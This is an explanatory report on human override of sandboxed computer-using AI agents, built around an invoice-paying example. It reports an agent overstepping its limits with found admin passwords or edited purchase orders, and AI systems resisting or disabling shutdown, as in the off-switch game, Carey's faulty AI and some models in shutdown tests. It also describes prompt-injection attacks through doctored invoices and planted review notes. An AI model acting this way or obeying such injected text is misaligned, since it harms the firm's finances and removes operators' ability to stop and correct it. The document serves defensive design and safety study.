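# Human Override and Supervisory Control of AI Agents in Sandboxed Interfaces

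## The AI's workspace, the machine beneath it and the people in charge

A computer-using agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it operate a computer by clicking, typing, opening files and running commands. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agentic systems as ones that use large language models to reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention. Because such an agent can do serious damage on a real machine, the usual advice is to confine it to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs, networks and devices the code inside it can reach. A sandboxed interface is the desktop, browser or terminal that the agent operates inside the sandbox. An override is any human intervention that prevails over what the agent is doing, from taking over the mouse to shutting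 everything down.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent, working in a virtual desktop, to match the firm's few hundred monthly supplier invoices against purchase orders and prepare the payments. The agent needs the invoice folder, the list of purchase orders and a login to the accounting website. It doesn't need the private files of whoever runs the machine, an administrator account or access to its own sandbox's settings. Yet simply installing the agent on an IT administrator's own laptop would probably give it most of this unneeded access.

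### How the agent acts

The model never touches the desktop. A program called the harness passes observations to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for programmers who build such agents, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. In the invoice run the work goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the bookkeeper's request and a list of the actions available, often with a screenshot of the desktop.
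2. The model returns a request in a fixed format: click the left button at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, for example, or type an invoice number.
3. The harness performs that action in the virtual desktop and captures the result, usually as a new screenshot.
4. The harness sends the result to the model, which chooses the next action.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, lists 17 kinds of action and includes sample code that stops after ten rounds. The limit is meant to prevent endless loops and the resulting bills, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions within those ten rounds.

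Some agents work from text instead of pictures. In a terminal, the harness returns the output of each command. OpenAI also describes a variant in which the model writes short scripts for the harness to run. Coding agents follow much the same cycle. According to *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), the harness assembles instructions, project files, earlier exchanges and tool descriptions for the model, the model plans an action, and the harness authorises and executes it.

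Authorising an action is separate from requesting it because a request is only a message until the harness acts on it. Before then, a rule or a person can still refuse it. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as selecting a supplier, entering an amount and pressing the submit button. A harness that checked only the first of these would let the payment through. Anthropic therefore advises programmers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to check before each action in the batch, since a single reply can complete a multistep operation.

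### What the agent can change

People often say "the AI" when they mean any of five different things. The agent's power over them varies a great deal.

| Part | What it is | In the invoice run | Can the agent normally change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its servers | The trained model and the computers that run it | A service in the model company's data centre | No; its actions affect only what the model receives next |
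| Harness | The program between model and desktop | The software that clicks and takes screenshots | No, provided it runs outside the guest |
| Guest | The system inside the sandbox | The virtual desktop, its browser and the invoice folder | Yes, within the permissions of its account there |
| Host | The system that runs the guest and can pause, inspect or delete it | The firm's server, or a rented cloud machine | No |
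| Control plane | The software and accounts that create, configure, watch and stop sandboxes and model workloads | The IT department's management console | No |

The accounting website is outside the sandbox, and the agent can change any records there that its login allows. Deleting the guest will not reverse a payment that the site has already sent to the bank.

The word "normally" in that last column matters, most of all for the harness. In Anthropic's reference implementation, the desktop and the program that runs the loop share one container, a lightweight kind of isolation. This protects the machine underneath, but an agent with enough permissions could in principle alter the harness, since both are inside the container. An operator can instead run the harness elsewhere and send only the commands into the isolated environment. Google Cloud's *Computer Use* describes a service that allows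 this. The platform creates an isolated browser, which receives clicks and keystrokes as requests from outside.

Software packages can reflect the boundary between guest and control plane. Agent Sandbox's *Computer Use*, the documentation of a project that supplies isolated environments for agents, points programmers to one kit for controlling the browser, command line and files inside a sandbox, and to another for managing the sandboxes themselves. The invoice agent needs the first kit, but with the second and its login, the agent could reconfigure its own sandbox.

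According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent's safety is a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. If that is right, a firm cannot use the model company's own tests to determine whether its invoice agent is safe. The same model might draft payments harmlessly from a locked-down desktop but cause serious trouble from an administrator's laptop.

### User, operator and model provider

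The user, here the bookkeeper, gives the agent its task. The operator, here the firm's IT department, controls the host and the control plane. The model provider trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. One party can hold several of these roles. For example, a freelancer who runs an agent on her own computer is both user and operator, and she has to separate the two roles with different accounts because she has no colleague to take one of them.

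AI companies use "operator" differently, which causes some confusion. Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave uses the word for companies and individuals who access Claude through its API, typically to build products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for its own models, calls the same party the "developer". The firm that builds the product often controls the host too. But if a software company wrote the invoice product and its customer's IT department ran it, only the IT department could pause the machine.

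Both documents deal with whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Documents and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking delegates it to them. The ranking sets which messages take precedence but gives nobody control over the machine. A bookkeeper who types "stop" needs the harness to deliver the message and the model to comply, whereas an operator can pause the guest from the host without either.

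The arrangement as a whole is called supervisory control, a term older than language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop of nine experts about the people who oversee aircraft, power plants and other automated systems. In its strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it. The computer closes a control loop by acting, measuring the result and acting again without waiting for the person. A computer-using agent fits this definition well enough, with screenshots as its sensors and clicks as its means of acting. The broader definition also includes computers that turn a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a display, with no immediate feedback.

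Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into five functions, and the bookkeeper performs all of them. She plans which invoices to process, instructs the agent, monitors its progress, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the results how to word next month's request. They describe intervening as interrupting the automatic loop to switch tasks, deal with an emergency, or make repairs. Their simplest example is a lift operator who notices a late passenger and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing. The operator doesn't need to understand the circuit behind the button to do this.

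In a takeover, a more involved kind of override, a person takes control of the mouse, keyboard or terminal that the agent was using, perhaps to finish a payment by hand. OpenAI requires such a handover for the final step of a password change. The operator can also override the agent without taking over these controls, by suspending its login to the accounting site or by freezing or deleting the guest virtual machine.

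All this assumes somebody notices the problem. Sheridan and Hennessy already thought that a supervisor of a complex, semi-automatic system could not be aware of everything happening in it at once. A bookkeeper with several hundred invoices is in the same position.

### Three ways the invoice run can go wrong

The most mundane is an ordinary mistake. The model returns a click as a pair of coordinates on a screenshot. If software shrinks the screenshot before it reaches the model and the harness doesn't adjust for that, the click lands in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* begins its advice with this problem. Suppose the click on the supplier menu misses and the previous supplier stays selected. The agent then enters the new amount and saves a draft with the right amount but the wrong supplier. Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes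 assumes an action succeeded without checking, and it suggests telling the model to take and assess a screenshot after every step.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems still did badly. Models have improved since then, but Anthropic's guide includes its warning alongside examples written for a much newer model.

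An agent can also cause harm by misunderstanding an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to "clear" the overdue invoices runs a similar risk.

The second danger, prompt injection, requires an adversary, who places hostile instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. The model receives this content through the same channel as everything else, and according to *BraveGuard* (2026) agents may fail to separate data from instructions. *A2AS* (2025) describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice, causing the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Staff cannot guarantee that they will verify every detail at scale, so the payment may go to the attacker.

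The hostile text does not have to look like a command. In one test from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent receives invoices, vendor records and purchase orders and must report suspected fraud. The attacker leaves the request unchanged but adds a note to the working files, claiming that staff have already reviewed the mismatched bank details on certain pages. The attacker wants the agent to rely on the note and leave those invoices out of its report.

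An agent that pays invoices needs more than a rule to ignore instructions in documents. The test agent in *I-HITL* (2026) has nearly this rule, since it must act only on instructions from the user. But the user tells it to review an inbox and pay the invoices in it, and each invoice states the amount and the destination. The agent therefore has to accept some of what an invoice states and distrust the rest, and no general rule about documents specifies which parts to accept. The purchase order and a bank account already on file are better guides, if the agent cannot edit either.

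Anthropic has trained Claude to resist prompt injections, and separate programs scan screenshots for them. The company still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions, and it tells customers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions. Whether better training will eventually solve the problem is unsettled. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) takes a pessimistic view. Under the specification for the paper's test emails, hostile and harmless versions must be within 15 words of each other in length, and the hostile one should fool a careful human reader. If attackers can meet that standard, a bookkeeper watching the agent may be no better than the agent at spotting the attack.

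The third source of harm is an agent that exceeds its authority in pursuit of its task, without any slip or attacker. For example, the accounting site might reject a payment because it exceeds the limit on the agent's account. The agent could then raise the limit with an administrator's saved password that it has come across, or edit a purchase order until the figures match. Both steps would advance the job that the bookkeeper assigned, but a human clerk would be dismissed for either. The experiment in *I-HITL* includes a spending policy, a one-time code sent by email and the possibility that the agent will extend its own authority, none of which the user's prompt mentions. The code seems a weak barrier, since an agent whose job is to read email could find it.

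OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids this conduct. The model must keep to an agreed scope even when stepping outside it appears to be in the user's best interest, and it must not pursue credentials, other resources or its own continued operation as goals. The document also states that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. In several incidents in 2026, agents went well beyond the limits their developers intended.

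In each of these cases the agent can do damage with access that somebody gave it or left unsecured, so one question is what the agent should be able to reach. OpenAI advises programmers to decide in advance which sites, accounts and actions an agent may use. For the bookkeeper, much depends on whether the agent's login can approve payments or only draft them. If it can only draft them, the misdirected click, the doctored invoice and the edited purchase order each lead to a bad draft rather than a bad payment, unless somebody approves the draft without reading it.

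Limits also fail when they are badly configured or the agent finds a way around them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six agencies from five countries, calls on organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to maintain ongoing visibility of their agents. Visibility helps only if someone who is watching can also act, so it matters who can intervene when the limit or the agent fails. The bookkeeper may have gone home, the IT department controls the host, and the model provider can stop responding to the harness but has no access to the firm's accounts.

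## Why control must not depend on the AI's software or consent

If the invoice agent's only stop button is a program on its own virtual desktop, the button works only while the agent leaves that program alone. An agent with enough permissions could delete the program, and an agent that accidentally freezes the desktop could make it useless. Security engineers faced much the same problem in the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal. Most of the reasoning for keeping control outside the sandbox still comes from their solutions.

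### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what the US Air Force would need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. Anderson worried mainly about malicious users, who have legitimate accounts and write programs to get at other people's data. He thought the systems then on sale offered almost no defence against them. Their operating systems ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory. Because an attacker could exploit a single mistake anywhere in that code, a defender had to show that it contained none, which Anderson considered virtually impossible for programs of that size.

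He proposed to take the security decisions out of this mass of code and give them to a small component, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the person behind that program may use. The list also covers the kind of use, so permission to read a file doesn't include permission to change it. Anderson required three things of any mechanism that does this job:

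- **Tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the mechanism, nobody can rely on its decisions.
- **Always invoked.** The check applies to the operating system as well as to users' programs, because an attacker can get the operating system to fetch something on his behalf.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test the whole mechanism, exhaustively if necessary.

Like Anderson's malicious user, a computer-using agent holds a legitimate account and can often write programs, whatever its aims. Suppose the firm adds a script that checks each of the invoice agent's actions. If the agent can edit the folder that holds the script, the script isn't tamper-proof. If the script checks only clicks and the agent can also open a terminal, the agent can bypass it. The firm might instead ask a second language model to judge each action. That model could catch many bad payments, but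 nobody can inspect it thoroughly enough to show that its judgements will be right, so it is a poor choice for making the final decision about what the agent can reach.

Anderson also considered restricting users to fixed queries or transactions so that they could not write programs. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because users can still probe for flaws with nonsensical commands and unexpected interruptions. A firm gets a similarly limited benefit from giving its agent a browser but no terminal.

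He presented the approach as a hypothesis of limited scope. The monitor contains programs while they run, but physical security, logins and communications need their own protection.

### Deciding what to allow

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for such mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so designers needed principles that would make flaws fewer and less serious. Several of these principles apply directly to the invoice agent.

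Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, as with the draft-only login to the accounting site. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the investigation afterwards. If money goes missing, the firm can rule out the agent's login, because that login could never have released the money.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. If the firm's server restarts overnight and the virtual desktop comes back a minute before its network rules do, the agent has a minute of unchecked access. They were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check. If the IT department suspends the agent's login at three o'clock but the accounting site still accepts a session it approved at nine, the agent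 can carry on working. They acknowledged that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt whoever is in the middle of a job.

A system with fail-safe defaults refuses anything that nobody has expressly permitted. If the IT department lists the websites the agent may visit and forgets a supplier's portal, the agent can't open the portal and the bookkeeper soon reports the problem. If the department lists forbidden sites instead and forgets one, the mistake may go unnoticed until the agent uses that site. The same reasoning favours a system that fails closed, denying actions when the checker itself is unavailable.

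Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, like a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. In the invoice run, the agent prepares a payment and the bookkeeper approves it with a login that the agent doesn't have. If she saves her password in the agent's browser, the agent can approve its own payments.

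Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against relying on records of tampering instead of preventing it, since a clever attacker can erase records stored inside the system. This is a good reason to keep the agent's activity log on the host.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their 1975 design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) reports that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had failed to thrive. A reference monitor needs the last two because it has to be small and check everything, but a firm that follows ordinary practice is likely to be weakest on them.

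### How a host keeps hold of a guest

The guest and the software that controls it often run on the same processor, so something has to stop the guest from taking over.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a simple hardware solution. The processor stores the lowest memory address the running program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. With a base of 50,000 and a size of 10,000, the program can reach addresses 50,000 to 59,999, and the hardware blocks access to all others. To prevent the program from changing these limits, the processor loads new ones only when a single "privileged state" bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor program at a fixed entry point, in the same step, so the program can call the supervisor without gaining its powers.

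A virtual machine monitor applies the idea to an entire guest operating system, giving each guest what looks like a computer of its own. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out formally what such a monitor must do:

- **Equivalence.** Programs in the guest behave as they would on a real machine, apart from timing and the amount of memory available.
- **Efficiency.** Harmless instructions run directly on the processor, so the guest loses little speed.
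- **Resource control.** The guest can reach only the resources that the monitor has allotted to it, and the monitor can take them back.

Resource control gives an operator power over the guest, but it is hard to achieve because the guest's operating system is normally written to run the machine itself. It will issue instructions that change memory limits or switch the processor's mode, as it would on real hardware. Popek and Goldberg called these instructions sensitive, along with any whose result depends on the processor's mode or the program's actual location in memory.

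Their theorem states that a virtual machine monitor can be built for any machine on which every sensitive instruction is also privileged. A sensitive instruction is one that could affect control of the computer. A privileged instruction works normally in the processor's supervisor mode but causes a trap in user mode, where the guest runs. In a trap, the processor halts the program, saves its place and passes control to the monitor. The guest therefore runs at full speed until it attempts a sensitive instruction, and the hardware then lets the monitor decide what happens. If the guest requests more memory, for example, the monitor can grant it from a spare allotment or refuse.

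*The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* gives a stricter version of the rule, in which all sensitive operations must be privileged. The 1974 proof shows only that following the rule is sufficient, so a machine that breaks it may still host guests by other methods, such as interpreting more of their instructions in software, which is slower. Even so, a single exception can prevent a machine from hosting a full monitor. The PDP-10, a computer of the period, could not host one because it had an unprivileged instruction that returned the processor to user mode.

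The proof also covers a simplified machine. It leaves out input and output devices and treats memory, but not processor time, as a resource. An agent's sandbox has a screen and a network connection, and pausing the agent means taking processor time away from it. A guest that only does harmless arithmetic might never cause a trap, so a real monitor also needs something like a hardware timer to get the processor back. Requests to devices need their own checks, which virtual machine products and containers handle differently.

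### Stopping from inside and from outside

Suppose the IT department notices that the invoice agent is paying the wrong supplier. Staff could stop it in two ways that depend on different things. They could sign in to the virtual desktop and run a command that ends the agent's program, or they could pause the whole guest from the host.

| | Stop command in the guest | Stop command on the host |
|---|---|---|
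| Access | A working login to the guest | A login to the host or control plane that the agent doesn't hold |
| Software that must work | The guest's operating system and the stop program | The host's operating system and the virtual machine monitor |
| What the agent could have altered | The stop program, its settings, or a scheduled task that restarts the agent | Nothing, unless the agent has got out of the sandbox or obtained an operator's login |
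| Cooperation needed | The agent's program must respond to a polite request to close; forcing it needs enough authority in the guest | None from any program in the guest |
| What staff must identify | Every program that the agent has started | The right guest, and any other guest working on the same task |

A person typing a command in the guest has no more authority there than an agent with an administrator's account. The agent's administrator privileges in the guest give it no authority on the host.

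When the stop inside the guest works, it can let the agent finish the current record and sign out of the accounting site, whereas a pause from the host may leave a payment half entered. A sensible operator would often try the guest stop first and use the host pause if it fails. But if the harness runs outside the guest, it can keep running and calling the model after the guest is paused, so the operator may also need to cut off the model.

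### An AI that accepts shutdown

Much of this machinery might seem unnecessary if the AI could be relied on to stop when told. Researchers call such an AI corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), following earlier work by Soares and colleagues, defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". An incorrigible system is like an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him, through legal technicalities or by manipulating his colleagues.

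An AI can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because avoiding shutdown is a step towards any goal that shutdown would leave unachieved. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes several attempts to remove this incentive. A designer can adjust the AI's rewards so that shutdown makes no difference to its score, or build it to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it. Another approach is to leave the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as information about their wishes.

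Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this kind of uncertainty is enough. A robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. It aims to do what is best for her, but it knows only the probabilities of different values of *U*. It can act immediately without consulting her, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

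Suppose first that she is a perfect judge. She allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Write E for an average weighted by the robot's probabilities. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. A robot that doesn't ask can either act, for E[*U*], or switch itself off, for 0. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

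E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

A robot never loses by deferring to a perfect judge, and it gains when it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad.

Suppose the invoice agent is in the robot's place, deciding whether to make a payment worth +10 if it is correct and −10 if it is wrong. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the payment is correct. Making it without review has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect bookkeeper has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops every wrong payment.

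If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the payment is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. If she errs one time in ten, that is 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is 2, the same as acting without her, so deferring is better only when *e* is below 0.4. At *e* = 0.5 her decisions are no better than chance, and deferring is worth 1.

Whether the agent defers depends largely on its confidence. If it is 95% sure of the payment, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so deferring is better only when she errs less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, an agent that expects to be right more often than not will defer only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself. This is worrying because an agent fooled by a doctored invoice would be confident and wrong, and would see little to gain by asking.

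Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a subtler model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, she misjudges about 27% of actions worth 10 or −10 and nearly half of those worth 1 or −1. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

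Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human intervened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of belief and error, on the grounds that the original's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

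A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch, as when the person pressing it is a small child. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and thought it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an agent that wrongly judges the bookkeeper supervising it to be no more reliable than a toddler would ignore her for the same reason.

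Designers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want is useless. The model also assumes that the agent can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If the agent had another way to find out, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning what she wants and then deciding what to do.

### Training that disregards interruptions

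The off-switch game covers a single decision, but when an AI learns by trial and error, repeated interruptions can also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. The robot now has more reason to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

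Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, separate from the task it is learning. Roughly, a robot is safely interruptible if many interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be right if nobody interrupted it again.

Whether a robot meets this standard can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods. Both keep a table of estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and after every step both move the relevant estimate towards a target:

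- **Q-learning:** the reward just received, plus γ times the estimate for the best action available next.
- **Sarsa:** the reward just received, plus γ times the estimate for the action actually taken next.

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a simplified warehouse job that ends after one box, with γ at 0.9, carrying the box is worth 1 once the robot is outside, and a shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning's estimate for the trip is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather, because the best available action is always to carry the box. Sarsa's estimate also includes the forced shutdowns, so it averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting earns 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside, while the Sarsa robot has learned to avoid the place where people interrupt it.

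Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and reported that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives Q-learning as an example of ignorance, because the agent behaves as if it will always act optimally in future and so effectively disregards the chance that someone will change its behaviour. The drawback of ignorance is that the warehouse robot goes out every time it rains, and someone has to keep bringing it back.

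The proof also relies on conditions that an office agent wouldn't meet. The robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, which is no longer possible once it makes a payment that nobody can reverse. The operator must have specified the right rewards. And early in training, the button must sometimes have no effect, so that the robot keeps exploring. The chance that it obeys then rises towards certainty. That may be tolerable in a simulation, but nobody would accept it in an emergency stop.

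### When the AI has the wrong goal

An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want must at least be unsure about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of an agent that isn't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it must learn.

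In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which it is and can advise the AI. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty AI then prefers the risky action in either case and takes it whatever the human recommends. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever advice she gives.

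Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the AI decides whether to follow it. Shutdown scores 0, and the AI's faulty scoring gives the risky action at least 2, so the AI would choose the risky action. The AI is uncertain about which outcome it faces but not about its scoring.

The result changes if the AI must shut down when told, whatever it calculates. The human asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one. A working AI then yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. This is the formal case for a hard override, but it fails if the AI can reach the risky outcome by a route the override doesn't cover. The faulty AI takes that route, and the average becomes negative again.

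Carey tried to make the AI accept shutdown by changing its rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI switch itself off, so the human gets nothing from it. Another version gives the AI, when it shuts down, the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the AI's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even trivially, perhaps because the AI can use the button's computing resources for something else.

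Carey chose the probabilities and payoffs to make the point, and they don't show how often real systems would fail this way. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves left the effects of a wrong specification for later work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI may be unable to identify a person's goal even when its list of possible goals is correct. If every action that suits her real goal would suit another goal equally well, an AI using standard methods can't become certain which goal she has, even if she acts perfectly. For example, a bookkeeper who opens the folder of overdue invoices may want to pay them or dispute them.

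Today's language models are very different from these simplified agents. In shutdown tests, some models have complied and others have sometimes resisted.

### What outside control adds

Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, for example that one small verified module works, rather than on all of the AI's values and beliefs being right. Anderson had asked for much the same thing in 1972, though not for AI. The host is the natural place for such a module because the host's commands don't pass through the agent's judgement. They work even if the agent is overconfident, has the wrong goal or has crashed.

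Host-level controls also work when the agent is cooperative but deceived. Suppose a hostile invoice includes a note saying that the IT department has approved the payment and wants no further interruptions. A perfectly obedient agent might comply because it would believe it was following its operator. The host grants authority by login, not by the text on a page, so the note has no effect on the pause command.

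A cooperative AI is still worth having. It can report a suspicious invoice before any person notices, stop cleanly when asked, and avoid using the gaps that Carey's faulty agent would exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's cooperation and the host's stop command each fail in one emergency out of 50. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency out of 2,500. But they may well not be independent, because an agent that has found an operator's password could ignore the request to stop and also disable the host's stop command.

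The operator must therefore be able to trust the host instead of the agent. In Saltzer and Schroeder's design, the supervisor sets the limits for every other program, so a mistake in the supervisor can give a user's program the wrong limits or even the supervisor's own privileges. Anderson despaired of checking 100,000 instructions, and a modern operating system has many millions of lines of code. People can still inspect, test and repair that code, but they have no comparably reliable way to check a model's goals. How much of the host's code they need to trust depends largely on how the sandbox isolates the guest.

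## How virtual machines and containers separate the AI from the host

Suppose a program started by the invoice agent tries to open the firm's salary spreadsheet. Because the program can't read the disk directly, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. The kernel checks what the program's account may do, then opens the file or refuses. It handles requests to use the webcam or a USB stick the same way.

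On an ordinary computer, that check offers little protection against the agent. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a Windows program normally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, as do any scripts the program launches. If an IT administrator started the agent, the spreadsheet opens. A sandbox changes which component handles the request, and some kinds also reduce how much of the host's own code the agent's programs can reach.

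### Restricted processes

The option with the least overhead is to run the agent's programs with fewer rights than the account they run under has. Windows does this with AppContainer, macOS with Seatbelt, and Linux often with Bubblewrap. The operator lists the folders the agent may use, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. On Linux, the operator can also add a system-call filter, which blocks whole classes of requests to the kernel. For example, a program that matches invoices never needs to load a device driver, so the filter can block every attempt.

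This adds almost no delay, and Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends it for coding agents, whose users want quick responses. But the agent's programs still share a kernel with everyone else's. A flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call could give the agent the kernel's powers, including access to every file on the machine.

Rules that the agent's own software enforces are weaker still. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on users' own machines, and three similar agents. In all four, the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code could bypass the file controls. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities,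 although established operating-system techniques would have fixed many of the weaknesses. Such agents also keep safety instructions in text files, but these only guide the model, and later text can override them.

### Containers

A container gives a group of programs their own view of the machine. Linux creates this view with namespaces, which provide separate versions of resources such as the file tree, the list of running programs and the network connections. The invoice agent can't open the salary spreadsheet because its container's file tree doesn't include that file. It can't use the webcam either, unless the operator has given the container access to it.

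Linux uses control groups to cap a container's memory and processor time, among other things. Namespaces don't set these limits. If the agent starts a script that keeps consuming memory, the kernel can kill the script before it uses up the host's memory.

Bubblewrap also uses namespaces and filters, so on Linux there is no sharp distinction between a restricted process and a container. In practice, a container usually also includes its own software, sometimes a whole desktop. Agent Sandbox packages a remote desktop, a code editor and a terminal as a "pod", one or more containers that the Kubernetes management system runs as a unit.

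The host's kernel handles every system call from a container, even when the container looks like a complete desktop. A kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it. The software that sets up containers also needs high privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can be just as serious.

### A second kernel in software

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When the agent's program tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it itself. In the original design, a separate helper process then opened the file if it was in a folder the operator had supplied. Only gVisor and its helper make requests to the host's kernel, and they use far fewer system calls than Linux normally offers. To break out, an attacker would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the small part of the host's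 kernel that gVisor still uses.

The extra work can slow programs considerably. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary containers and found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor, large downloads 2.8 times as long, and opening a file, in the worst case, 216 times as long. Google has since redesigned how gVisor intercepts calls and opens files, so these figures probably overstate today's slowdown. Even in 2019, the delay would have been barely noticeable for a program that mostly waits for a website, but severe for one that opens thousands of small files.

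### Micro virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Modern processors run this kernel in a guest mode, which provides the traps that Popek and Goldberg's monitor relied on. The processor also translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that the host maintains. The guest can't address any part of the host's memory that the table doesn't map.

When an agent in a virtual machine tries to open a spreadsheet, the guest's kernel looks for it on a virtual disk, which is usually a large file on the host. The host receives requests to read particular blocks of that disk, rather than a request to open a spreadsheet. If the operator never copied the spreadsheet to the virtual disk, no block contains it, so the agent can't find it there even with full administrator rights in the guest, which let it override every permission on the disk.

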